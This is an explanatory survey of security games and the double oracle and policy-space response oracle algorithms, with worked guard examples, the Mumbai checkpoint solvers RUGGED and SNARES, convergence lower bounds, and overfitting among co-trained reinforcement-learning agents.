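# Double Oracle and Policy-Space Response Oracles for Training Attackers and Defenders in Security Games

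## Security games, best responses and the three-part training loop

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, whose resources are too limited to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses how to attack. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems built on such models for airport checkpoints, air-marshal schedules, Coast Guard patrols, fare inspection and wildlife protection. Solving a security game means finding a good way for the defender to randomise, given that the attacker will look for the weak spot. Standard methods can solve small games. Double oracle, an algorithm from 2003, and its 2017 successor, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), are for games with too many strategies to list. Both start with a few strategies for each side, solve the game limited to those strategies, search for new strategies that beat the solution,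 add them and repeat. PSRO typically searches with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

### One guard, three sites

Suppose a company owns a fuel depot and two warehouses, A and B, and employs one night guard. An attacker will hit one of the three sites. If the guard is there, the attack fails and nobody gains or loses anything. Otherwise the company loses 10 for the depot or 5 for a warehouse. The attacker's gain always equals the company's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The payoff matrix lists the defender's utility, a number for how good the outcome is, for every pair of choices.

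| Guard's position | Attack on depot | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Warehouse A | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Warehouse B | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as guarding the depot. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its expected utility is the average of the matrix entries, weighted by their probabilities.

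A guard who stands at the depot every night loses 5 every night, because an attacker who has noticed the habit goes to a warehouse. This is the attacker's best response, meaning that no other choice earns more against this defender. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, start from the problem that attackers can use surveillance to exploit a predictable defence. But randomising carelessly can increase the loss. A guard who picks each of the three sites with probability one third leaves the depot open two nights in three, so an attacker who always goes there gains 6.67 on average, compared with 5 against the guard who never moves.

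The guard's best mixture is to be at the depot with probability 0.6 and at each warehouse with probability 0.2. The attacker then expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 from hitting the depot and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from hitting either warehouse, so learning these probabilities through surveillance doesn't help the attacker choose a site. The attacker's matching mixture is 0.2 on the depot and 0.4 on each warehouse, and the defender then expects to lose 4 wherever the guard is. The attacker hits the most valuable site least because the guard is usually there. Neither side can gain by changing only its own mixture, which makes this pair of mixtures a Nash equilibrium.

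The general model has the same structure. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give every target $t_i$ four numbers: a utility for each side if the defender covers the target when the attack comes, and one for each side if not. Let $G_i$ be the defender's utility from an attack on $t_i$ with cover in place, and $B_i$ the utility from an attack without it. If the attacker hits $t_i$ with probability $a_i$ and the defender covers it with probability $c_i$, the defender's expected utility is

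$$\sum_i a_i\,\bigl(B_i+c_i\,(G_i-B_i)\bigr).$$

The model requires only that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender's gain need not equal the attacker's loss, and when they differ the game is general-sum. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if the attacked target is covered, while the defender gets −20 and the attacker gets 30 if it is uncovered.

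### Why nobody can list the strategies

The company has three pure strategies. At Los Angeles International Airport, where police assign canine units to terminals, there were roughly 800 possible assignments, few enough for a computer to go through them all. Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that with 100 targets and 10 interchangeable resources, there are 1.7 × 10¹³. If payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender covers it, they can avoid listing every assignment by using 100 coverage probabilities instead.

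The shortcut fails when the players move, observe and react. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) models a ranger who sees a poacher's footprints during the patrol and may follow them. A pure strategy in this game is a rule that maps everything the player has observed and done so far to the next action. In a simplified case with five possible actions, ten moves, and one yes-or-no observation between moves (footprint or no footprint), the ranger can face 1,023 different histories. A rule must name an action for each, so there are 5¹⁰²³ possible rules, a number with more than 700 digits. In computer networks, the number of possible actions at each step can also be very large. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulated network for attack and defence, a single action may address any subset of the machines, and a network of only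 20 machines has over a million subsets.

A complete rule of this kind is a policy. Each policy counts as one strategy, however elaborate, so the payoff matrix of the full game would need a row or column for every policy.

### Does it matter whether the attacker is watching?

In the usual security model, the defender first commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker learns its probabilities through surveillance before choosing what to do. The best commitment, assuming that an indifferent attacker picks whichever option suits the defender, forms a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The attacker sees the mixed strategy but not the action drawn from it on a given night. Conitzer (2016) stresses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the leader would have no reason to randomise if the follower saw the draw.

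In a zero-sum game, committing to a mixture first neither helps nor hurts the defender. An attacker who best-responds to a known mixture does the defender as much harm as possible, so the best commitment is the mixture with the smallest worst-case loss, known as the minimax solution. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the smallest loss the defender can guarantee equals the largest gain the attacker can guarantee, so the same mixtures make up the Nash equilibria. The company's 0.6–0.2–0.2 mixture loses 4 whether or not the attacker has watched the guard.

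In general-sum games, the leader's payoff can differ between committing first and moving simultaneously, as Korzhyk and colleagues show with a two-by-two game. The leader picks *a* or *b* and the follower picks *c* or *d*. The payoffs, leader's first, are (1, 1) for *a* with *c*, (3, 0) for *a* with *d*, (0, 0) for *b* with *c*, and (2, 1) for *b* with *d*. If both move at once, *a* always earns the leader 1 more than *b*. The follower can work this out and picks *c*, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin flip between *a* and *b*, the follower earns 0.5 either way and breaks the tie by picking *d*, so the leader gets 2.5. Commitment helps the leader here because it influences the choice of a follower whose interests are not simply the reverse of the leader's.

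However, this result depends on how the follower breaks the tie, since an indifferent follower who chose *c* would leave the leader with 0.5. Bulinski and colleagues prove that, for almost all payoffs, an optimal commitment that requires randomisation leaves the follower another best response that hurts the leader. The leader can usually prevent this by shifting the probabilities slightly (51 per cent on *b* yields 2.49 here), though a follower who is only roughly rational may still not choose the best response. Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because options that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

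For many security games, the choice between the two concepts is harmless even when payoffs are not zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues show that if a resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of the group, and the attacker hits a single target, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash strategy. Airport checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals do not because they must fly complete round trips. An algorithm that computes Nash equilibria also finds an optimal commitment in zero-sum games, but in general-sum games this has to be checked.

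### Fixing the opponent

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions in sequence. It observes something about its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward, and observes again. Its policy determines the action at each point. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Many applications discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent can learn without knowing the rules of the environment, by trying actions in a simulator and adjusting its policy according to which ones lead to high total rewards.

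This no longer holds when two agents learn at the same time. The attacker is part of the defender's environment, so when the attacker's policy changes, the consequences of the defender's actions change too. If the attacker's policy is fixed, the attacker is just another source of randomness, and the defender faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The optimal solution to that problem is, by definition, a best response to the attacker's policy.

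The same holds if the fixed opponent is a mixture. In the version Murphy describes, the training program draws one opposing policy from the mixture at the start of each practice episode and then applies standard reinforcement learning. The learner does not know which policy was drawn, but its observations during the episode may reveal it, and a good response can use that information. Such hidden information makes the problem harder. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) acknowledge in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* that the defender in their network game formally faces a partially observed problem, and they assume for their analysis that it can reconstruct the hidden state from past observations.

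### The loop

If each side keeps switching to its best response to the other's latest policy, the two can cycle forever. When the guard stands at the depot, the attacker goes to A. The guard then moves to A, so the attacker goes to the depot, the guard returns there, and so on. Double oracle and PSRO break the cycle by keeping a pool of every policy found so far for each side and training each new policy against a mixture of the opponent's pool instead of the opponent's latest policy. The restricted game is the game in which both sides may use only the policies in their pools.

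1. Fill the matrix. A simulator plays each defender policy in the pool against each attacker policy, usually many times, and the average utilities go into the payoff matrix. On later passes only pairings that involve a new policy are missing.
2. Choose a mixture. A meta-strategy solver turns the matrix into a meta-strategy for each side, that is, a probability distribution over its pool. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game; PSRO allows other rules.
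3. Train a response. With the attacker's mixture fixed, an oracle looks for the defender policy that does best against it, and another oracle does the same for the attacker. In double oracle the response is exact. In PSRO it is usually whatever a reinforcement learner reaches in the time available.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and return to the matrix.

The training loop consists of the matrix, the solver and the oracle. The cases in later sections differ mainly in how their designers built each part. With exact oracles, the loop stops when neither side's best response improves on its current mixture. At that point no policy, inside or outside the pools, does better, so the equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

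When an oracle is learned, failure to find an improvement is weaker evidence of an equilibrium, because training may have fallen short. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), one oracle is approximate, so the paper describes the end point of its loop as an approximate equilibrium. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more explicit term, "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that no improvement was found with the computing available.

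### Three places for utility

All three parts of the loop use utility, but in different forms. The learner maximises a training reward, usually given step by step. The matrix holds a single number for a whole contest between two policies. The solver applies some criterion to those numbers to set the probabilities.

In the simplest design, all three parts of the loop use the same objective. Lanier and Vorobeychik give the attacker a reward at each step and the defender the negative of that reward. The learner maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards, and the same sum defines the utility of a policy pair. The solver looks for an equilibrium of the resulting zero-sum matrix game.

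Designers can change any one of these three quantities without changing the others. If attacks on the depot are rare, a learning guard gets almost no feedback, and a small bonus for each site visited may speed up training, while the matrix still records only the losses. A policy that is excellent at collecting bonuses may be mediocre at preventing losses, so it helps to separate the training reward from the response objective, the quantity by which a finished response is judged. The solver need not look for an equilibrium either. One rule in the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues maximises the product of the players' utilities. This criterion comes from bargaining theory and makes some sense where interests overlap, but little for a guard and a burglar. Whenever the three quantities diverge, the stopping argument above needs rechecking, because "no better response" has to mean better by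 the measure in the matrix.

### Regret and exploitability

A player's regret is the gap between what the player earns and the most the player could have earned against the same opponents. For player $i$, with $\sigma$ standing for everyone's mixtures and $\sigma_{-i}$ for those of the others,

$$\rho_i(\sigma)=\max_{s_i'}\,u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma).$$

The maximum runs over all strategies in the full game. Suppose the defender's pool holds only "guard the depot" and the attacker's only "hit A". Neither player has an alternative within the restricted game, so both have zero regret there. In the full game, the attacker still has regret 0 because it earns the maximum of 5 against this guard, but the defender has regret 5 because it could have saved 5 by guarding A.

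The sum of the regrets, here 5, is called NashConv, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is a related measure for two-player zero-sum games, but authors scale it differently. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the word often means the sum, whereas Murphy divides by two and would report 2.5. The total can also be split by comparing each side's worst case with the equilibrium value of 4. A guard fixed at the depot loses at most 5, which is 1 worse than equilibrium, and an attacker fixed on A may earn nothing, which is 4 worse. The 1 is the more useful figure for judging how safe the guard's schedule is.

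Computing any of these requires a best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. A trained response earns at most as much as the true best response, so the regret measured with it is only a lower bound, apart from sampling error. A low figure may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker was poorly trained.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much an approximate oracle understates exploitability in games where the exact answer is available. Against a player who acts at random in Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, the true NashConv is 4.74. Their neural-network learner found 4.07, and a version that stored values in a table found 4.72. In a far larger poker game, against a player who always calls, the learner found 1.61 of a possible 2.33, while a simple search with a hand-written poker rule found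 2.31. Against a random player the ranking reversed: of a possible 8.80, the learner found 8.71 and the search found 5.69. The size of the understatement thus depends on how well the oracle suits the opponent, so no fixed correction will remove it.

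## Hidden sensors and city checkpoints: the double oracle algorithm

Double oracle comes from a problem in which exact best responses are quick to compute, so a defence cannot look strong merely because its opponent was badly trained. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must cross a building to reach a goal. The robot has a map but does not know where an adversary has hidden sensors. It cannot detect them, so it cannot change course when it comes into view. It wants a short route that keeps it out of sight. In a security game, the robot would be the intruder and the sensors would belong to the defender.

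If the robot knew where the sensors were, it would face ordinary route planning. The planner divides the map into cells and gives every move a cost: the distance, plus a penalty if a sensor covers the cell. The complete list of these costs is a cost vector, and each placement of the sensors has its own. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, then finds the cheapest route. Since the robot does not know the placement, McMahan and colleagues look for the mixture of routes with the lowest worst-case expected cost:

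$$\min_{p}\;\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p,\;c\sim q}\,[V(\pi,c)].$$

Here $V(\pi,c)$ is the total cost of policy $\pi$ under cost vector $c$, $p$ is the robot's mixture over policies, and $q$ is the adversary's mixture over placements.

The problem is tractable because costs add up along a route. If $f(\pi)$ lists how often policy $\pi$ makes each move, then $V(\pi,c)=f(\pi)\cdot c$, and the expected cost against a mixture of placements equals the cost on a single map that averages their costs, weighted by probability. For example, if a placement with probability 0.3 adds a penalty of 10 to a cell that no other placement covers, that cell has a penalty of 3 on the averaged map. The best response to any mixture of placements is therefore a shortest path on the averaged map.

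This works only because the robot learns nothing on the way. A robot that could detect sensors might check a corridor before entering it, and planning for such checks is a much harder, partially observed problem.

### Adding routes one at a time

A single linear program, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints, can describe the whole game. But it needs a variable for every possible move in every cell, and a general-purpose solver doesn't exploit the fact that half the problem is a shortest-path search. McMahan and colleagues do so with Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for splitting large linear programs into smaller ones.

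Their single-oracle algorithm keeps a pool of routes for the robot and a complete list of cost vectors for the adversary. It starts with any mixture of placements, such as the uniform one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest route against that mixture, and the route goes into the pool. A small linear program then finds the mixture of placements that is worst for a robot limited to the pool:

$$\max_{q,\,\theta}\;\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\le f_j\cdot Cq\ \text{ for every route } j \text{ in the pool},$$

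where the columns of $C$ are the cost vectors and $q$ must be a probability distribution. The new mixture goes back to Dijkstra's algorithm, and the run ends when the route it returns is already in the pool. The solution of the small program also gives the probabilities with which the robot should use its routes. Once the computer has worked out what each route costs under each placement, the size of this program depends only on the number of routes and placements, however large the building is.

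This approach needs the complete list of cost vectors, which can be too large to store. With 100 possible positions and two sensors, there are 4,950 placements, and each needs its own cost vector if a cell seen by both sensors costs no more than a cell seen by one. On the finest map that McMahan and colleagues used, 32 cost vectors took up about 236 megabytes. At that rate, 4,950 would need about 36 gigabytes, and their computer had half a gigabyte. The solution is to keep a pool of placements for the adversary too, and to add a second oracle that finds the best placement against the robot's current mixture.

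### Two pools and two bounds

The double oracle algorithm applies to any finite zero-sum matrix game. Let the row player pay the column player, let $V(p,q)$ be the expected payment when they play mixed strategies $p$ and $q$ respectively, and let $v^*$ be the value of the full game.

1. Put one arbitrary strategy in each pool.
2. Solve the restricted game. Call the equilibrium mixtures $p_i$ and $q_i$.
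3. Among all rows of the full game, find the best response $r_i$ to $q_i$. Record the lower bound $v_\ell=V(r_i,q_i)$.
4. Among all columns, find the best response $c_i$ to $p_i$. Record the upper bound $v_u=V(p_i,c_i)$.
5. If both responses are already in the pools, or if $v_u-v_\ell$ is below a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add them and return to step 2.

A column player who uses $q_i$ receives at least $v_\ell$ on average against every row, so $v^*$ cannot be lower. A row player who uses $p_i$ loses at most $v_u$ on average against every column, so $v^*$ cannot be higher. The gap between the bounds equals the sum of the two players' regrets, or NashConv. A run can therefore stop early and still return mixtures with a known maximum error. The bounds can get worse from one iteration to the next, so an implementation should store the best ones so far and the mixtures that produced them,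 as McMahan (2006) does in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*.

The algorithm always ends at an equilibrium. It must stop, because every iteration that does not stop adds at least one strategy to a pool and the game has only finitely many. When it stops because both responses are already in the pools, the two bounds are equal. The mixture $p_i$ is the row player's best against $q_i$ within the pool. Since $r_i$ is also in the pool, its loss against $q_i$ cannot be lower than that of $p_i$, and since $r_i$ is the best response in the full game, its loss cannot be higher. Hence $v_\ell=V(p_i,q_i)$, and the same reasoning for the column player gives $v_u=V(p_i,q_i)$. So $p_i$ guarantees the row player a loss of at most $v^*$ and $q_i$ guarantees the column player a gain of at least $v^*$, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the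 full game.

### A run with three sites

Suppose a defender can guard one of three sites. If the attacker hits an unguarded site, the defender loses 6 at site 1, 3 at site 2 or 1 at site 3. An attack on a guarded site causes no loss. The attacker gains what the defender loses. The algorithm starts with "guard 1" and "attack 1".

| Iteration | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | Restricted equilibrium | Loss in it | Bounds | New strategy |
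|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guard 1 | attack 1 | guard 1; attack 1 | 0 | 0 and 3 | attack 2 |
| 2 | guard 1 | attack 1, attack 2 | guard 1; attack 2 | 3 | 0 and 3 | guard 2 |
| 3 | guard 1, guard 2 | attack 1, attack 2 | guard 2/3, 1/3; attack 1/3, 2/3 | 2 | 2 and 2 | none |

In the first iteration, the defender's best response to "attack 1" is already in the pool, but the attacker can gain 3 by switching to site 2. In the second iteration, the attacker always hits site 2, so the defender's best response is to guard it.

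In the third restricted game, both sides must use mixed strategies. As with the night guard, each side's mixture leaves the other indifferent. The attacker expects to gain $6\times 1/3=2$ at site 1 and $3\times 2/3=2$ at site 2, and the defender expects to lose 2 whichever site it guards.

Now the oracles check every strategy in the full game, including those for site 3. Attacking site 3 always succeeds but earns only 1, less than the attacker's current average of 2. Guarding it leaves the other two sites open, so the defender would lose $6\times 1/3+3\times 2/3=4$ on average. The oracles add neither strategy, and the run stops with a third of the game's strategies unused. If site 3 had been worth more than 2, the attacker's oracle would have returned it and the run would have continued.

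### The laser-tag map

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a map of Rangos Hall at Carnegie Mellon University, where they had set up overturned tables and boxes as obstacles for robots playing laser tag. In their illustrated example, the robot can head for any of three goals, and the opponent places one sensor at one of four locations, facing one of eight directions. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each move to an adjacent cell. Being in view adds 20 next to the sensor and 10 at its maximum range, so long detours can be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the robot randomises over several routes. The opponent uses four of the 32 placements with probabilities 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28, and hardly ever uses the rest.

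The timings compare double oracle with solving the single large linear program in CPLEX, a commercial solver. They are from 2003, on a 1 GHz processor, so the ratios matter more than the absolute times.

| Map (cells) | Sensor placements | Linear program (s) | Double oracle (s) | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
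| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 | 17 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 | 15 |

Double oracle was up to 476 times faster than CPLEX, but CPLEX was running short of memory on the three instances where it did worst, so the 30-fold and 12-fold gains on the smallest map are a fairer guide. The low iteration count is perhaps more striking. Each iteration adds at most one route, so fewer than fifty routes were enough on maps with an enormous number of possible paths.

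Double oracle also beat the single-oracle version on all seven instances, most clearly where there were many placements. The sensor oracle simply scored every placement, so it does not explain the advantage. McMahan and colleagues credit the algorithm's tendency to find mixtures of few strategies, which leaves fewer large cost vectors to handle. However, the experiments used at most 328 placements, far fewer than the thousands that had motivated the second oracle.

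### Checkpoints in Mumbai

After the terrorist attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the problem as a game on a network whose nodes are intersections and whose edges are streets. The attacker starts at one of several sources, such as a landing point on the coast, and chooses a path to a target. The defender puts $k$ checkpoints on streets. If the path crosses a checkpoint, the attack fails and both sides get 0. If not, the attacker gains the value of the target and the defender loses the same amount. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 intersections, four checkpoints can be placed in about 10¹⁰ ways, and the attacker has at least 10¹² paths.

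An earlier method, RANGER, avoids this explosion by working only with the probability of a checkpoint on each street. It estimates the chance of catching an attacker by adding the probabilities along the attacker's path, but if two checkpoints lie on that path, the sum counts one capture twice.

Jain and colleagues show the effect on a tiny network. Three parallel streets lead from the source to a target worth 1, and one more street leads from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. RANGER puts probability 3/5 on each parallel street and 1/5 on the last one, and estimates that the attacker will gain 0.40. But the attacker can gain at least 0.53 by going for the far target, while the best defence would limit the gain to 0.44. The error grows without limit as the value of the far target grows. On 45-node road maps of Mumbai, RANGER's solution was suboptimal in 90 per cent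 of trials, with an average error of 215 compared with an average target value of 500.

Jain and colleagues' RUGGED algorithm applies double oracle to complete allocations and complete paths, so it counts each capture once. It solves the restricted game with a linear program and uses integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, as oracles.

The defender's oracle receives the attacker's mixture, which uses path $j$ with probability $a_j$ to reach a target worth $T_j$. It sets $\lambda_e=1$ for each street $e$ that gets a checkpoint and $z_j=1$ for each path that the checkpoints block:

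$$\min_{\lambda,z}\;\sum_j (1-z_j)\,a_jT_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_j\le\sum_{e\in \text{path } j}\lambda_e,\qquad \sum_e\lambda_e\le k.$$

The attacker's oracle takes as input the defender's mixture, which uses allocation $i$ with probability $x_i$. For each target, it solves a program to find the path that maximises the target's value $T$ times the probability of getting through, $T\sum_i x_i(1-z_i)$, where $z_i=1$ if the path crosses any checkpoint in allocation $i$ and $0$ otherwise. Constraints ensure that the selected streets form a connected route. The oracle then keeps the best path across all targets.

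Both problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems with no known fast method. To show this for the defender's problem, Jain and colleagues use the set-cover problem of deciding whether $k$ sets from a given collection together contain every element. They turn each element into an attacker's path and each set into a street shared by the paths of its elements. Then $k$ checkpoints can stop every path exactly when $k$ sets can cover every element.

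The attacker's problem is similar to the robot's, but Dijkstra's algorithm no longer solves it. The robot's total penalty grows with each sensor it passes, whereas the attacker can be caught only once, so a second checkpoint from the same allocation adds no risk. The risk of taking the next street therefore depends on the streets already taken.

The hardness proof uses this dependence to encode 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause holds. Each clause consists of three literals (a variable or its negation) and holds if at least one of them is true. Every path through the network includes one literal from each clause and then, for each variable, either the variable or its negation. Each of the defender's equally likely allocations closes all the streets that carry one literal. A path that includes both a variable and its negation is blocked by more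 allocations than one that does not, so a path with a risk of only one half exists exactly when all the clauses can hold at once.

RUGGED solved real maps even though the problem is hard in the worst case, but its running time rose steeply with the number of checkpoints. On the 252-node map, it took 17 seconds with one checkpoint and nine and a half hours with four. When time is short, users can stop the algorithm once the gap between its bounds is small enough. On an artificial 50-node network with two checkpoints, that gap fell to 1 per cent of the highest target value after about 210 iterations, while the exact solution took 310.

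### Better responses in place of best ones

Most of RUGGED's running time went into the oracles, and most of that computation was unnecessary. The loop can make progress with any strategy that does better against the opponent's mixture than the current one does, and it needs a true best response only to prove that no such strategy is left. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) use this fact in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* to design a faster algorithm, SNARES. It tries a fast heuristic first and calls the integer program only if the heuristic fails to improve on the current value by at least 0.001. The final guarantee is therefore the same as RUGGED's, up to this tolerance.

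The defender's heuristic is greedy. It weights each street by the sum, over all the paths that use it, of the path's probability times its target's value. It puts a checkpoint on the street with the highest weight, removes the paths this blocks, recalculates the weights and repeats until no checkpoints are left. Because additional checkpoints have diminishing returns (submodularity), a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy allocation prevents at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the loss that the best allocation would prevent. The attacker's heuristic modifies Dijkstra's algorithm to track which allocations a partial path has already run into, so that it counts each only once. It keeps only one partial path for each intersection, so it can miss the best route, and it has no comparable guarantee.

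SNARES also starts with larger pools. It finds the smallest set of streets that separates the most valuable target from the sources, and samples checkpoint allocations from that set. For each allocation, it adds a short path that avoids the checkpoints where possible.

On random 50-node networks with five targets and three checkpoints, RUGGED took an average of 330 seconds. The fuller pools alone reduced this to 77 seconds, and the heuristics alone reduced it to 4.5 seconds. With the heuristics, the attacker's integer program ran in only 16 per cent of iterations and the defender's in under 2 per cent. Starting RUGGED with randomly chosen allocations slowed it to 435 seconds, so a larger starting pool does not always help.

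| Checkpoints, 252-node Mumbai map | RUGGED (s) | SNARES (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.19 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 626.25 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 2,014.14 | 16.19 |
| 4 | 34,344.70 | 30.77 |

The RUGGED times come from the 2011 experiments, probably on a different computer, but that can explain little of a thousandfold difference. SNARES also solved the game on the whole city's road network, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. There, the game took longest to solve with an intermediate number of checkpoints. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, two hours for five, 130 seconds for ten and 101 seconds for fifteen. Such peaks make running times hard to predict, and *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, a later study of the same kind of game, warns that solvers able to handle tens of thousands of streets can still take days when the inputs change.

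One response to changing inputs is to learn from games already solved. In *CAP-DO*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study inspection games in which the possible inspections and attacks stay the same but target values and costs change. They train a model to rank actions by how useful they were in earlier runs, and put the top-ranked ones in the starting pools. Double oracle then proceeds as usual and accepts a result only if the gap between the bounds is small enough. A bad ranking can slow the search but cannot produce a false certificate, because the bounds hold whatever the pools contain. In games with up to 9,880 actions per player, this method produced more certified solutions within a fixed number of iterations than starting from scratch. Wang and colleagues also prove that if no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the gap for an old pair of mixtures grows by at most $2\delta$, so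 a defender can bound how far yesterday's schedule might fall short today.

### When every strategy has to enter

The proof that double oracle terminates does not rule out the pools growing to include every strategy first. Sometimes this is unavoidable. Suppose one player secretly chooses a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The only equilibrium gives all $2^k$ strings equal probability, so both pools must end up with all of them. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, do not consider this example very damaging, because the algorithm finds a good approximation early. After $2t$ iterations, neither player can gain more than about $1/t$ by deviating.

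In their main example, double oracle takes exponentially long to approach a trivial equilibrium. Two players each choose a number from 0 to $n-1$. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. Otherwise the player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players choose $n-1$.

Suppose both pools start with 0. The best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. Once both pools contain 0 and 1, both players choose 1 in the restricted equilibrium, and the best response is 2. The pools keep growing by one number at a time until they reach the largest, and until then a best response always wins 2 points, the most the game allows. If the players write their numbers in binary, one digit per move and without seeing each other's digits, 20 moves are enough for over a million numbers. Each additional move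 doubles the number of iterations, although the description of the game grows only in proportion to the number of moves. Zhang and Sandholm prove that even with random starting strategies, the expected number of iterations grows in proportion to $2^k$ for a game of $k$ moves.

A common stopping rule would also fail in this game. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, implementations usually stop when the value of the restricted game changes by less than some threshold between iterations. Here that value is 0 in every iteration, so the run would end almost immediately, with both players still as exploitable as possible. The gap between the upper and lower bounds would show that the algorithm had not converged.

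The way the oracle breaks ties can greatly affect how long the algorithm takes. Suppose the larger number wins 1 point whatever the margin, so that every number larger than the opponent's is an equally good response. The algorithm finishes at once if the oracle returns the largest number, but takes exponentially long if the oracle always returns the next number up. Zhang and Sandholm's bounds for games in which both players see everything assume that the oracle breaks ties in this unhelpful way, whereas their bound for the original number game, with its hidden digits, holds however ties are broken.

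McMahan had encountered a related problem in poker. If the opponent's current mixture never enters some part of the game, even foolish behaviour there counts as a best response. A policy chosen this way is of little use once the opponent goes there. McMahan's oracle therefore spreads probability over all equally good actions. The target mixture also always includes a little of the opponent's best strategy so far, which tends to visit more of the game.

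These results rule out a general guarantee of speed, but they don't show how fast the algorithm will be in a particular security game. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of iterations are typically enough for strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. Some variants have better guarantees. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Iterative Algorithm for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Extensive-form Games with Imperfect Information*, add sequences of moves to the restricted game instead of complete strategies, so the restricted game can combine the opening of one response with the continuation of another. The number of iterations is then at most polynomial in the size of the game tree, though the tree can grow exponentially with the number of moves. Replacing the equilibrium with a different mixture of opponents does not by itself guarantee fast convergence. Zhang, Yang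 and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for any rule that chooses the mixture using only the pool's payoff matrix, there is a game in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first.

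## PSRO: best responses learned by reinforcement learning

The oracles for sensors and checkpoints relied on a compact description of the game, such as a map with additive costs or a road network that fits into an integer program. When both sides move, observe and react over many steps, designers often have only a simulator. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the planner with a reinforcement learner, which can learn from a simulator alone, and called the method policy-space response oracles. The paper started from a flaw in the usual way of training several agents together.

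### Agents that know only their training partner

In independent reinforcement learning, each agent runs its own learner and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which therefore changes as they learn. Lanctot and colleagues drew attention to a second problem, overfitting, in which an agent may learn to play well only with the agents it trained with.

They measured this in a game of laser tag. Two agents move around a small grid, and each sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent that hits the other twice with its light beam scores a point and sends the other back to a starting position. The researchers repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run and had each pair play 100 episodes.

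The results form a joint-policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the total reward of pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold the total reward of pairs that had never met. If $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the mean of the other cells, the proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

On the smallest map, agents that had trained together earned a reward of 30.44, while agents that had trained separately earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2 per cent. On the largest map, where the agents saw less of the grid, the reward fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7 per cent. All the agents came from the same training procedure, so the unfamiliar partners were no weaker than the familiar ones. The loss was only 0.3 per cent in a game about gathering apples and 2.2 per cent in one where both agents had to reach a destination,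 presumably because those games require little coordination.

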